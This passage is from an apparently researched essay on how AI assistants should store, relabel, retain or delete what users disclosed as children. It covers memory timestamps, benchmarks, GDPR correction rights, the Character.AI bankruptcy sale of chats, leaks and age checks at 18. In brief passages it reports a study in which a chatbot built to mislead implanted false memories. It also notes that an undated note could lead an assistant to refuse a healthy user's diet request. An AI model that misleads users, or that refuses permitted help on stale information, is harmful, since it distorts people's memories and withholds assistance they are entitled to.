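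A date also doesn't show whether the user presented something as temporary. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave three models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida", and had them write notes. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" and left the other statement unchanged. It never did the reverse. In a smaller test on statements from real chats and existing benchmarks, the models dropped the form "has been doing" about half the time. "I've been skipping meals" has that form, so "Skips meals" is a likely note.

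Telling the models to preserve the tense helped some and made others worse. Keeping the user's own words worked better. Panthi and colleagues tested a record with four fields: the user's words, a short version of the fact, the grammatical form and the date. They gave a second model, GLM-5.2, a task that relied on the stored fact and counted how often it went ahead without checking with the user. With ordinary notes, it went ahead only on the "works" version in 23 pairs and only on the "is working" version in 19, so the user's original phrasing made almost no difference. With the four-field records, those counts were 113 and 18. Other models responded less to the verb, and one, Kimi K2.6, went ahead more often on "is working". Keeping the user's words preserves the evidence, but a later model may still misread it.

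### Two timelines for one fact

Database designers have long distinguished when something was true from when someone recorded it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) traces the formal version of this idea to 1985. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to apply it to an assistant's memory, with four dates for each entry.

Suppose the woman mentions in June 2032, when she is 20, that she and her father have got on well since 2029. The store would then contain two entries:

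| | Hates her father | Gets on well with her father |
|---|---|---|
| True from | March 2026 | 2029 |
| True until | 2029 | Blank |
| Recorded | March 2026 | June 2032 |
| Superseded | June 2032 | Blank |

The software has closed the old entry without deleting it. The dates show that the assistant's picture of her was wrong for about three years, but they don't imply that she was wrong at 14.

Zep, one of the memory systems in the sycophancy tests, works roughly like this. A model compares each new fact with similar stored ones, and if two conflict, the software sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, describes this as resolving contradictions by marking facts as no longer valid rather than overwriting them.

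*SodaMem* (2026) also separates the date when a user mentions an event from the date when it happened. This matters in the uncle's case, because a girl may say at 14 that he abused her when she was nine. It will remain true that the abuse happened, however old she gets.

These dates help only if the model receives them when it answers. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) observes that systems typically use dates only to filter search results. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories, although Zep does give the model each fact's date range.

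A more basic weakness is that an entry gets an end date only when something contradicts it, so the end date for "Skips meals" could stay blank long after she has gone back to eating normally. When Panthi and colleagues displayed an empty end date as "valid until: not set", every model they tested rated temporary facts as more likely to still hold. "Unknown" would be a better label. Chao and colleagues' prototype has a similar status for cases where new information casts doubt on an old fact but doesn't establish what replaced it.

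Software can also close an entry that should stay open. In one of Spencer's tests, a system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and an entry for a passing cold then superseded it. The same mistake could leave the penicillin allergy out of an answer about antibiotics.

### Rewriting the summary

The assistant's summaries need the same treatment as its individual notes. *TSUBASA* (2026) instructs a model to combine conflicting notes into one sentence of the form "previously X, but as of [Date] now Y". *TransMem* (2026) stores a separate record of each change, including the old preference, the new one, the reason for the change and the date it took effect.

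A model may do better with a sentence that mentions the earlier statement than with a list of dated entries. Spencer asked models about facts that had since changed. They answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the current note mentioned the earlier value in prose, and 72 when the software showed them the old and new entries separately, because that put outdated values back into the model's context. A company could keep the full table in its database and give the model only this: "At 14, said that she hated her father. At 20, said that they had got on well since she was 17."

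### How well assistants handle updates and time

LongMemEval, a 2024 benchmark, tests an assistant with questions about a long chat history. Some questions concern facts the user has updated, and others require reasoning about dates. The table combines results from Rasmussen and colleagues with those in *Cognis* (2026), which presents a newer memory system.

| Setup | Updated facts | Questions about time |
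|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, full history | 76.9% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o mini with Zep | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o, full history | 78.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o with Zep | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Cognis | 92.3% | 84.2% |

With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the answers, Cognis scored 92.5% on questions about time. Assistants have clearly become good at this kind of test, through both better memory systems and better models. But Cognis updates a fact by replacing the old one. That is enough for questions about the current value, but it loses the history that reinterpretation is supposed to keep.

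Questions about how someone changed are harder. Some questions in PersonaMem, a multiple-choice benchmark, require an assistant to trace how a user's preferences evolved. On the benchmark's longer histories, the memory system TransMem answered 62.3% of these questions correctly with a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen. That was less than four percentage points above the 58.6% the same model scored by guessing with no history. Giving the model the complete history worked better than any memory system on these questions, which is another reason to keep the original chats.

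*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) scored assistants on whether they used current information and deducted points for relying on outdated information. Across three kinds of task, worth 300 points in total, six memory systems lost an average of 18.2 points this way after a week of simulated conversations and 29.5 after three months. The researchers also examined 25 bad recommendations from the system that did best at recommending, and found that in 16 of them it had failed to discard an outdated memory.

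Results are much worse when the user never states the change. On Chao and colleagues' test of implied changes, Zep scored 6% with GPT-4o mini. Their prototype did far better overall, but scored only 32% to 43% when the assistant had to apply the change to a question that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one. A request for a diet plan is this kind of question.

The best practical argument for age labels is that software can add "said at 14" without detecting whether anything has changed, which is hard to do when the user doesn't mention it.

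### One remark in three forms

Suppose the woman asks at 22 for a diet plan to lose five kilograms before summer. The table shows three ways the assistant might have stored her remark about skipping meals, and how each should affect the answer. The table is an illustration, not an experimental result. Panthi and colleagues tested verbs and dates, but not ages or remarks about health.

| Stored note | What the model can conclude | A sensible response |
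|---|---|---|
| "Skips meals." | She does this now, either by choice or because something is wrong. | Ask about her current eating before giving a plan. |
| "Skips meals. Recorded March 2026." | The remark is eight years old and may no longer apply. | Give a moderate plan, and ask whether she has a regular eating pattern. |
| "At 14, in March 2026, said she had been skipping meals. No later mention." | She had a difficulty as a teenager that may have been brief. | Give a moderate plan with regular meals and no fasting. Ask whether she has any health condition or past trouble with eating, as it might ask anyone. |

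Because the note is undated, an assistant might wrongly refuse to help a healthy woman lose weight, or it might mistake skipping meals for a preference and design a plan with one meal a day. The second mistake would be worse if she had once been ill.

With the third note, the assistant doesn't need to mention what she said at 14. It chooses a slightly safer plan because of the old remark, and she loses very little by this if the problem is long over. If she asks for 800 calories a day, the same note is a reason for more concern, though the assistant should respond to that request with care even without a note.

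How much "no later mention" means depends on how much she has talked to the assistant. Let *p* be the chance that a problem at 14 continues at 22, and *m* the chance that she would have mentioned it again if it had continued. If she would not have brought it up once it was over, the chance that it continues despite her silence is

*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*)

If *p* is 20% and *m* is 90%, because she discusses food and health every week, the result is about 2%. If *m* is only 10%, because she uses the assistant mainly for homework and work, the result is about 18%, and the assistant has learned almost nothing from her silence. The label should therefore include how much she used the assistant in the meantime. People also hide eating problems, which lowers *m* even for someone who talks to the assistant every day.

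### How people make a story of their own past

Besides accuracy, reinterpretation has the advantage of resembling what people do with their own memories. In a 2000 paper, "Getting a Life", the psychologists Tilmann Habermas and Susan Bluck argued that people first become able to construct a life story in adolescence. Younger children can describe an event well, but teenagers learn to connect events across years, explain how one led to another and find themes that make the whole story theirs. Habermas and Cybèle de Silveira later collected life stories from 102 people aged 8, 12, 16 and 20, and found that these connections became stronger with age.

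Dan McAdams, another psychologist, treats identity partly as a story that a person keeps revising. He has written about redemption sequences, in which someone describes a bad period as leading to something good. A woman might say at 22 that the months when she skipped meals taught her to ask for help. She could not have said that at 14. She could still say it at 22 if the record were deleted, but keeping the record would let her check the story against what she wrote at the time.

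McAdams and Jennifer Pals distinguished a person's broad traits, her goals and concerns, and the story that connects them. Dash and colleagues use part of this framework to interpret ChatGPT's memories. The desires and intentions that ChatGPT tends to record belong with goals and concerns, which change as people grow up. Without dates, a woman's goals from ages 14 and 22 would look like contradictory goals she held at the same time.

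This research supports keeping old disclosures and putting them in order. It gives much weaker support for having the assistant explain them, because Habermas and McAdams studied stories that people told about themselves.

### When the assistant becomes the author

An assistant that summarizes a user's quarrels with her father as "went through a difficult phase with her father as a teenager" has decided what they meant. If her father was violent, the summary is false and could do harm, and it sounds so reasonable that she might not challenge it.

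Such a sentence can then influence later ones. Dash and colleagues found that on average 47% of a memory's words appeared in the message that triggered it, and 84% appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories. They suggest old memories may shape new ones. A longer history would contain more matching words anyway, so the higher figure is only weak evidence. But Liu and Zhao's experiments showed directly how far repeated rewriting can move a memory away from what the user said.

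The risk is greatest for what the girl said about her uncle. "At 14, said that she hated her father" is a fair way to record a feeling, because feelings change and readers can expect that from the age. But in "At 14, said that her uncle abused her", the age and the word "said" can suggest that a child was confused or exaggerating. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when someone gives a speaker less credibility because of a prejudice about who the speaker is. A model that has learned to discount anything labeled as said in childhood could do this to every such report. Adding "unconfirmed" would make this worse, and it might not stop the model from asserting the claim, since models in Spencer's tests still asserted claims with that label.

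Automatic superseding is dangerous here too, because children sometimes withdraw true reports of abuse. Zep gives priority to newer information, which is sensible for an address but not for these reports. Lindsay Malloy, Thomas Lyon and Jodi Quas examined 257 cases of child sexual abuse that the authorities had substantiated, and reported in 2007 that about 23% of the children had recanted at some point. Recanting was more common when the abuser was a parent figure and when the other caregiver did not support the child, which suggests family pressure more than false accusations. If the girl wrote at 15 that she had made it all up, a system that gave priority to the latest statement would close the original entry. The system should keep both statements open, in her own words and with their dates.

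Reinterpretation can also create new sensitive information. "Recovered from disordered eating" is a medical conclusion that nobody with medical training has reached. Even the label "no later mention" requires the software to search eight years of chats for signs of trouble with food. A woman who never asked for that search might reasonably object to it, and European law would probably treat the search as processing data about her health.

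### Letting her see and edit it

One safeguard would be to let the adult see and edit every rewritten memory. Namvarpour and colleagues call for user-controlled memory in AI companions for similar reasons. Reviewing saved memories may be manageable. In Dash and colleagues' study, the 65 people who had saved memories averaged about 32 each, which someone could review in an evening, though a person who had used an assistant since childhood would have more. But nobody could approve every version of a summary that the software continually updates.

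Reviewing the notes can also upset the user. A woman who opens the list to correct a note about her father may come across a painful one about her uncle.

A company could reduce both problems by setting different rules for labels and rewording. Adding a date and an age changes nothing she said, so the software could do it automatically. Any rewording would need her approval, and the software would show her the original beside the new version. It would never propose rewording a report of abuse.

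The assistant should also keep the original beside her edits, because adults remember their own adolescence poorly. Daniel Offer and colleagues interviewed a group of boys at 14, then asked 67 of them at 48 about the same period. The researchers reported in 2000 that the men's recollections matched their earlier answers no better than chance. A woman who is sure she never hated her father may be right that she was only having a bad week when she said so, or she may have forgotten. Either way, she is entitled to have the assistant follow her present account, and keeping the old words does no harm if the assistant does so.

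### The right to correct a record

European law gives her some support. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, she can have inaccurate data about her corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of her own. If she tells a company that its data about her are inaccurate, she can also require it to stop most uses of the data while it checks, which works like a temporary seal.

Whether a childhood disclosure is inaccurate depends on how the company recorded it. In the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, the Court of Justice held that a candidate cannot use the right to correct inaccurate data to change wrong answers in an exam. His script was meant to show what he knew that day, and his mistakes showed it accurately. By the same reasoning, "At 14, said that she hated her father" is accurate for as long as the company keeps it. The user could add a statement to it but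 could not make the company change it. If the record instead says "Hates her father", the assistant uses it to describe her now, and she can demand a correction if it is false.

Since 2023, California has also given consumers a right to correct inaccurate personal information, which likewise takes into account the nature of the information and what the business uses it for. This right probably helps her in the same way, though it is less certain to help with the assistant's own inferences.

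The right could be awkward if her uncle used it. A company cannot determine whether he did what she described, so it could not properly replace her account with his. An entry that recorded only what she said and when would be accurate whatever he claimed, but he could more easily dispute a note that stated his guilt as a fact. Her exact words and their date therefore protect her report better than anything the assistant could write about it.

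## What deletion destroys and what retention exposes

A woman may one day need the exact words she typed at 14, and she can't recover them if the company has deleted them. Keeping them, however, risks exposing them to someone else. Institutions that look after children have decades of experience with the harm caused by destroyed records. The risk of exposure became much easier to see in late 2026, when a bankrupt chatbot company auctioned its users' chats.

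### Adults who wanted their files

Graham Gaskin spent most of his childhood in care in Liverpool, and as an adult he asked for the city's file on him. The council released only the documents whose authors consented. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the United Kingdom had violated his right to private life, because no independent body could decide whether he should see the rest. The court recognized that people in his position have a vital interest in getting the information they need to understand their childhood.

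In a project called MIRRA, Elizabeth Shepherd and colleagues at University College London later studied why adults who grew up in care ask for their files. Many wanted to know why they had entered care, or to fill gaps in their memory that other people could ask relatives about. The files often disappointed them. Whole passages were blacked out, and social workers had recorded their own judgments of the child but little of what the child said.

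A chat log, by contrast, holds much of what the child said and hardly anything from the adults around her. Most people who grew up with their parents have photographs and family stories, so they would miss a log less than Gaskin missed his file. A log could matter much more to a girl in care, or to one whose family later denies what happened. Nobody yet knows how many adults will want their old chats.

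### How long institutions keep childhood records

England's rules on keeping a record depend on what an adult is likely to need it for.

| Record | How long institutions keep it |
|---|---|
| Local authority's file on a child in care, England | Until the 75th birthday |
| Records of child sexual abuse, as England's inquiry recommended | 75 years |
| Records of child sexual abuse, as Australia's royal commission recommended | At least 45 years |
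| Child's hospital record, England | Usually until the 25th birthday |
| Child's hospital record, California | At least until the 19th birthday, and never less than seven years |

The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse in England and Wales recommended the 75-year period in its 2022 final report because victims may take decades to ask for their records. Australia's royal commission had found that the survivors who spoke to it in private took an average of 23.9 years to tell anyone about the abuse. A rule that deleted everything at 18 would have destroyed the record before most of them were ready to use it.

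These periods were designed for schools, churches and councils, which had a duty to the child and sometimes failed in it. An AI company usually plays no part in the abuse, and it may not know that it holds a record of it, because nobody has read the chat. The company may also not last 75 years. Character.AI opened its app to the public in 2022 and filed for bankruptcy in 2026.

### Time limits for abuse claims

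Legal deadlines affect how long the record about the uncle could be useful. In England and Wales, someone abused as a child has traditionally had three years from her 18th birthday to sue, although a judge can allow a late claim. In February 2025 the British government said it would abolish this limit for child sexual abuse claims. Prosecutors in England and Wales face no time limit for serious sexual offences.

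California has no deadline for civil claims over childhood sexual assault that happened in 2024 or later. For earlier abuse, the victim generally has until she turns 40 or until five years after she discovers that the abuse caused her psychological injury, whichever is later. If the girl's uncle abused her in 2021, she could sue until at least 2052.

The longer someone has to bring a legal claim, the more useful a record from the time of the events becomes. When English judges decide whether to allow a late claim, they consider how far the delay has weakened the evidence. A dated chat still contains the same words after 30 years, when witnesses may have died or forgotten what happened.

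### Whether a chat could serve as evidence

Chats with an assistant already serve as evidence. After Adam Raine died, his father found Adam's conversations with ChatGPT and printed more than 3,000 pages of them. The family's lawsuit relies heavily on these conversations.

In an abuse case, the chat would mainly support the woman's own testimony. English criminal courts can admit a witness's earlier complaint about an offence as evidence that it happened. American federal courts generally admit an earlier consistent statement to rebut a claim that the witness invented her story. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), a child abuse case, the Supreme Court held that the witness must have made the statement before she had the alleged motive to lie. If the uncle's lawyer argued at a trial in 2034 that she was lying to get money, a chat from 2026 would be a strong answer, but it would be weaker against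 the claim that she already had a grudge at 14.

The chat also has a weakness that a diary lacks, because the assistant may have put ideas into her head. Samantha Chan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by showing 200 people a video of a crime. Those whom a chatbot then asked questions, some of them misleading, formed more than three times as many false memories as those who were asked none. The researchers had built the chatbot to mislead, so ordinary assistants should do less harm. Still, a court would need the full transcript, including the assistant's side, to see whether the girl raised the abuse herself. A derived memory such as "Her uncle abused her" would be almost useless as evidence, since it shows neither what she said nor what prompted it.

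If she relied on this chat, the uncle's lawyers would probably ask for her other chats too. They would look for exaggerations or a message in which she took back the accusation, and they might also find what she wrote about her father.

### Giving her a copy before deletion

A company could give the woman a copy of everything and then delete its own. She could keep the file as she would a diary, which would resolve most of the worry about losing a personal record.

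It is less satisfactory as evidence, because anyone can edit a text file. The company could fix this with a digital signature. Its software would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sign the hash with the company's secret key. Years later, anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the file was unchanged, even though the company had kept no copy. The signature would prove that her account held those words on that date, but not that she typed them or that they were true, and a court would still need to trust that nobody had misused the company's key.

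The practical difficulties are greater than the technical ones. ChatGPT users can already export their data, but OpenAI's download link expires after 24 hours. A woman who turns 18 in her parents' house may have nowhere private to keep a file about her uncle. People also lose phones and forget passwords. Those who leave home suddenly are probably the most likely both to lose the file and to need it later.

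A copy on an old laptop also doesn't help the assistant warn her about penicillin. So it is worth providing a signed copy when records are deleted, but the copy is a poor reason to delete them automatically.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, including some that posed as therapists and doctors. It accepted users from the age of 13 and became very popular with teenagers. After several families sued over deaths and self-harm, it barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

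The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive cited legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology but did not want the chats, so the company needed another buyer for the app and everything its users had written.

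Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer, including effective age checks and a ban on training models on chats beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The company then published a standard contract for bidders that contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

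American bankruptcy law has offered some protection since 2005. The change followed the case of Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' details and then tried to sell them, including children's names and birthdays. In 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have Toysmart's list destroyed. Under the 2005 law, if a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal information, the company can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy or with a court's approval. The court can approve the sale only after an independent expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, has had a chance to advise.

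The protection depends on what the policy promised, and Character.AI's was hard to interpret. The company argued that its policy allowed the transfer. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. The office also quoted a Character.AI chatbot that described itself to a user as a "safe, confidential space". A 14-year-old would be far more likely to rely on the chatbot's description than on the policy.

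*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge, Brendan Shannon, at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. The bankruptcy office appointed one, Lucy Thomson, on November 18. She must report on the privacy problems before any sale, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

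By then the company had chosen a lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old and offered $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the signed contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users for consent again and freeing the buyer from liability for past chats. Character.AI's assurances about consent and minors would expire when the sale closed.

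In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned sale of Character.AI chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) explains that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address, and the company had assigned some accounts a risk score. The topics included self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The buyer would not have to honor deletion requests and could resell the data. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude children's chats from any sale.

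Shannon let the bidder go ahead on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete it by the end of the month.

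The price shows that any one person's secrets are worth little money. Even if the app, the brand and the models were worth nothing, the buyer paid only about $1.50 for each US account. At that rate, someone could have bought and destroyed the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors for a little over $3 million.

A bankruptcy court can impose conditions on a sale or refuse it, and pressure from the states seems to have won something for children. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, therefore went too far in describing bankruptcy as a free way out of "all your privacy obligations". When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policy. About 1.9 million customers had asked for deletion by June of that year, which suggests that many people act when they see warnings in the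 news, but someone who chatted with a character for three months at 14 may not remember having an account.

### Which childhood chats are left out

Character.AI announced on December 2 that no "accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data" would go to the buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company did not define "under-18 users", which could mean people who are under 18 now or people who were under 18 when they wrote the chats.

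The first reading is much more likely. The company is excluding whole accounts, and an account has only one current age. It also promises that existing users will keep their "chat histories without interruption", with no exception for the years before they turned 18. If the first reading is right, an 18-year-old's chats from when she was 14 will go to the buyer with the rest of her account.

The states asked for the second reading. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, quotes their argument that state law bars the sale of chats that "were created when they were minors". The judge could still write that into his order.

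If users aged 13 to 17 were evenly spread across those ages, roughly a fifth of those who were chatting in November 2025, when the company barred minors, have since turned 18. About three-fifths of those who were chatting in late 2023 have too. Excluding chats by the user's current age therefore misses most of the older childhood chats, and it misses more with every month a sale takes.

Neither reading protects children who claimed to be adults when they signed up. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that the states say the company may have filed many children's data as adults' data. The exclusion also doesn't cover what the models learned, and Rijo reports that the assets for sale included all of the company's AI models and their weights. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*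 that the company told the bidder it had records of where each model's training data came from. The court could therefore at least find out which models are affected.

The announcement also leaves open what will happen to the accounts that stay behind. If the company deletes them, a 17-year-old would lose everything she had written, while the chats an 18-year-old wrote at 14 would pass to a stranger, and each might have preferred the other's outcome.

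### When a court stops deletion

A company may have to keep a chat even after the user deletes it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. The order covered chats from most consumer accounts, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. Wang denied one user's request to join the case to protect his own conversations.

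OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In a separate ruling that November, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A girl with no part in the lawsuit who deleted a conversation about her uncle in June 2025 therefore could not ensure that it was gone, though it was very unlikely that anyone read it.

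Legal demands for one person's data are rarer but more dangerous to her. In 2025 US investigators obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data in a child exploitation case, and prosecutors in Los Angeles cited the ChatGPT prompts of a man accused of starting the Palisades fire. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff held that a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude about his case were not privileged. American federal courts protect what a patient tells a psychotherapist, but no similar rule covers an assistant. If the woman were fighting for custody of her own children at 32, her former partner's lawyer might ask for whatever she had told an assistant about food and her family.

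A seal would not prevent any of this, because a court can also demand records that the assistant itself never uses.

### Leaks

In January 2026, two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read some 50,000 conversations between children and AI toys on the website of Bondu, the toys' maker. The company fixed the flaw quickly and said it had no evidence that anyone besides the researchers had used it. In December 2024, some Character.AI users briefly saw other people's chat histories.

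A leak of therapy notes shows what could happen if assistant chats were stolen, though nobody has yet used a large leak of such chats for blackmail. In 2018 a hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 he demanded money from the patients individually. Some of them had been children when they saw the therapist. A patient who asked for deletion in 2019 would have been too late.

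Old records can also expose people who left school long ago. In December 2024, hackers broke into PowerSchool, a company that stores school records, and stole data that included details of people who had been pupils in Toronto as far back as 1985. Many were in their forties or fifties and had probably never heard of PowerSchool.

A record is more likely to leak the longer a company keeps it, even if the risk in any one year is small. At a 1% chance per year, the chance of a leak is about 8% over eight years and 45% over 60. The 1% is only an illustration, but because the risk accumulates, a 75-year retention period suits a few important records much better than a whole childhood of chats.

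### The four disclosures

The **penicillin allergy** is the easiest to decide. Hardly anyone would care if it leaked, and losing it could be dangerous, but only occasionally, because about 10% of Americans have a penicillin allergy on their medical record while fewer than 1% are truly allergic. The company should keep the note, and the assistant could suggest that she ask a doctor about a test. The result would go in her medical record, where a dentist or hospital is more likely to look for it.

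What a girl told the assistant about skipping meals becomes less useful as years pass without her mentioning it again, while the chance of exposure keeps growing. It could still help if she has a crisis at 19. By 30, the assistant would probably learn little from it that she had not said more recently, but a life insurer or an opposing lawyer might still find it useful. This favors deleting it after some years and giving her a copy, unless she has raised the subject again. If she was ill enough to need treatment, her medical record is a better source than the chat.

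There is least reason to keep what she said about **hating her father**. Deleting it would take away something like a diary page, which a copy would replace. If it leaked, it could hurt him and damage a relationship that may have recovered. But if he was violent, her complaints are also evidence, and software may not be able to tell them apart from an ordinary "I hate my dad", so there is good reason to offer her a copy before deleting anything.

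Deletion and retention could both do the most harm in the case of **what her uncle did**. The chat may be the only record from the time, and she may not want it for another 20 years. This disclosure would also hurt her most if a stranger read it, and it names a man who has had no chance to respond. Neither deleting it nor leaving it readable on a company's servers for decades is acceptable.

A better choice is to encrypt the transcript with a key that only the woman holds, so that the company cannot read it and a buyer, a hacker or a court with an order against the company would get only unreadable text. Proton, a Swiss company, already stores the chat histories of its assistant, Lumo, in roughly this way. The company still handles the words while the model is answering, and a court could still order the woman to produce them.

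If she lost the key, the record would be gone. To guard against this, the software could split the key into three parts so that any two can open the record. She would hold one, the company another, and an independent body such as a survivors' charity the third. No holder could read the record alone, and she could recover it with the charity's help even if the company no longer existed. Callisto, an American nonprofit, has offered something similar to students since 2015. They can write a time-stamped, encrypted account of a sexual assault and decide later whether to report it.

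## Who decides at 18, and by what procedure

An encrypted transcript, a signed copy and a partial deletion all require the woman to choose, so a company needs a way to ask her and a default for when she doesn't answer. It also has to know that she has turned 18 and which of the assistant's memories of her come from before then.

### How a company knows her age

ChatGPT asks for a user's age at sign-up and also predicts it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day she is active and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the birth date she gave, and it can change over the years. An adult whom the system misclassifies as a teenager can correct the error through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is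 misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly placed in the teen version.

Mistaking a minor for an adult is worse for childhood disclosures than the reverse, because the account's status then doesn't change when the user turns 18. In March 2026 The Decoder relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of cases. With roughly 100 million ChatGPT users under 18 a week, that would be about 12 million people.

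OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would assume a user was under 18 whenever it was unsure. The tests in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* cast doubt on whether this works. Accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version over many days, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers used prepared prompts, so their accounts may have lacked some signals that a real child's account would give.

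Voice and face analysis don't solve the problem. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemini estimated young children's ages from recordings, it was off by an average of 1.5 years. Guessing seven for every child would have given an average error of 1.1 years. Face analysis is better at keeping children out. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the best algorithm in a US government test had a false positive rate of 1.7% when people had to look at least 25 to pass. But another company had only just brought its average error for East African faces below 3.5 years, which is still far too large to identify anyone's 18th birthday.

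### Working out her age when she wrote

Even a correct answer about the woman's age today may not show how old she was when she wrote a particular message, because age labels are calculated from the birth date in her account. Suppose she claimed to be 18 when she signed up at 14. When she is 22, her account lists her as 26, "Hates her father" is labeled "said at 18", and a search for childhood records finds nothing. In general, if she added *e* years to her age, the company will miss everything she wrote between 18 − *e* and 18.

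Verifying her age later may not fix this. Persona sends OpenAI either a date of birth or an age estimate, and an estimate from a selfie can show that she is an adult now but not when she became one. She can't edit her date of birth in ChatGPT's age setting, and the option to verify disappears from it once ChatGPT has identified her as an adult. She has no obvious way to tell ChatGPT that she was a child when she wrote her early chats.

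A model could try to infer a user's age from her chats. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this and tested on invented Chinese conversations. Talk about school was an unreliable clue, because a parent helping with homework, a university student and an adult remembering her schooldays all use similar words. The system therefore has to decide whether each clue is about the user as she is now. Its average precision was 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the same model asked directly.

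When there was too little evidence, the researchers' system labeled the speaker as not a minor, although they stress that this doesn't verify adulthood. A company that seals childhood records should instead treat the speaker as a minor in such cases, because the woman can reopen an adult memory that the software sealed by mistake. Guessing in either direction is too risky when the software deletes records automatically.

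The simplest method is to ask the user which chats she wrote as a child. A woman who says she wrote certain chats at 14 is claiming control over her own record, so she has little reason to lie and the company has little need for proof. The company should make her sign in again first, in case someone else has her phone.

### The notices ChatGPT sends

OpenAI notifies teenagers about a week before it removes their teen protections and reminds them on or shortly before the day. It was still rolling out these automatic transitions in late 2026. Users who are still under 18 can verify their age to keep the protections, and adults can review their safety settings and turn the sensitive-content filter back on. Neither option concerns what ChatGPT remembers about them.

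OpenAI has already built most of what a memory review would need, including a trigger date, a message and a settings page. But OpenAI also notifies a linked parent, so the girl's father would know which week she gains control of her account. He can't read her chats, but he could stand beside her while she opens them. A notice about childhood records should go only to her, and she should have years to act on it, since she may still be living in his house at 18.

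### School records change hands

American schools have handled a similar transfer since 1974, under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). The law gives parents the right to inspect a child's school records, to ask for corrections and to control most disclosures to outsiders. These rights pass to the student automatically when she turns 18 or enters college, whichever comes first. Her parents can lose access immediately, although the school may still show them her records in a health or safety emergency, or if they claim her as a tax dependent.

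FERPA changes who controls the file but not what it contains. If the student thinks an entry is misleading and the school refuses to change it after a hearing, she can add her own statement. She has no general right to have the file destroyed.

That is tolerable for a school file, which mostly sits unread until someone has a reason to look, but an assistant might use an old remark at any time. A company that copied FERPA exactly would do roughly what ChatGPT does now, giving the new adult full control without changing what the assistant remembers. FERPA does show that the law can transfer rights to a young adult on a fixed date, whether or not she knows she has them.

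### Biobanks ask again

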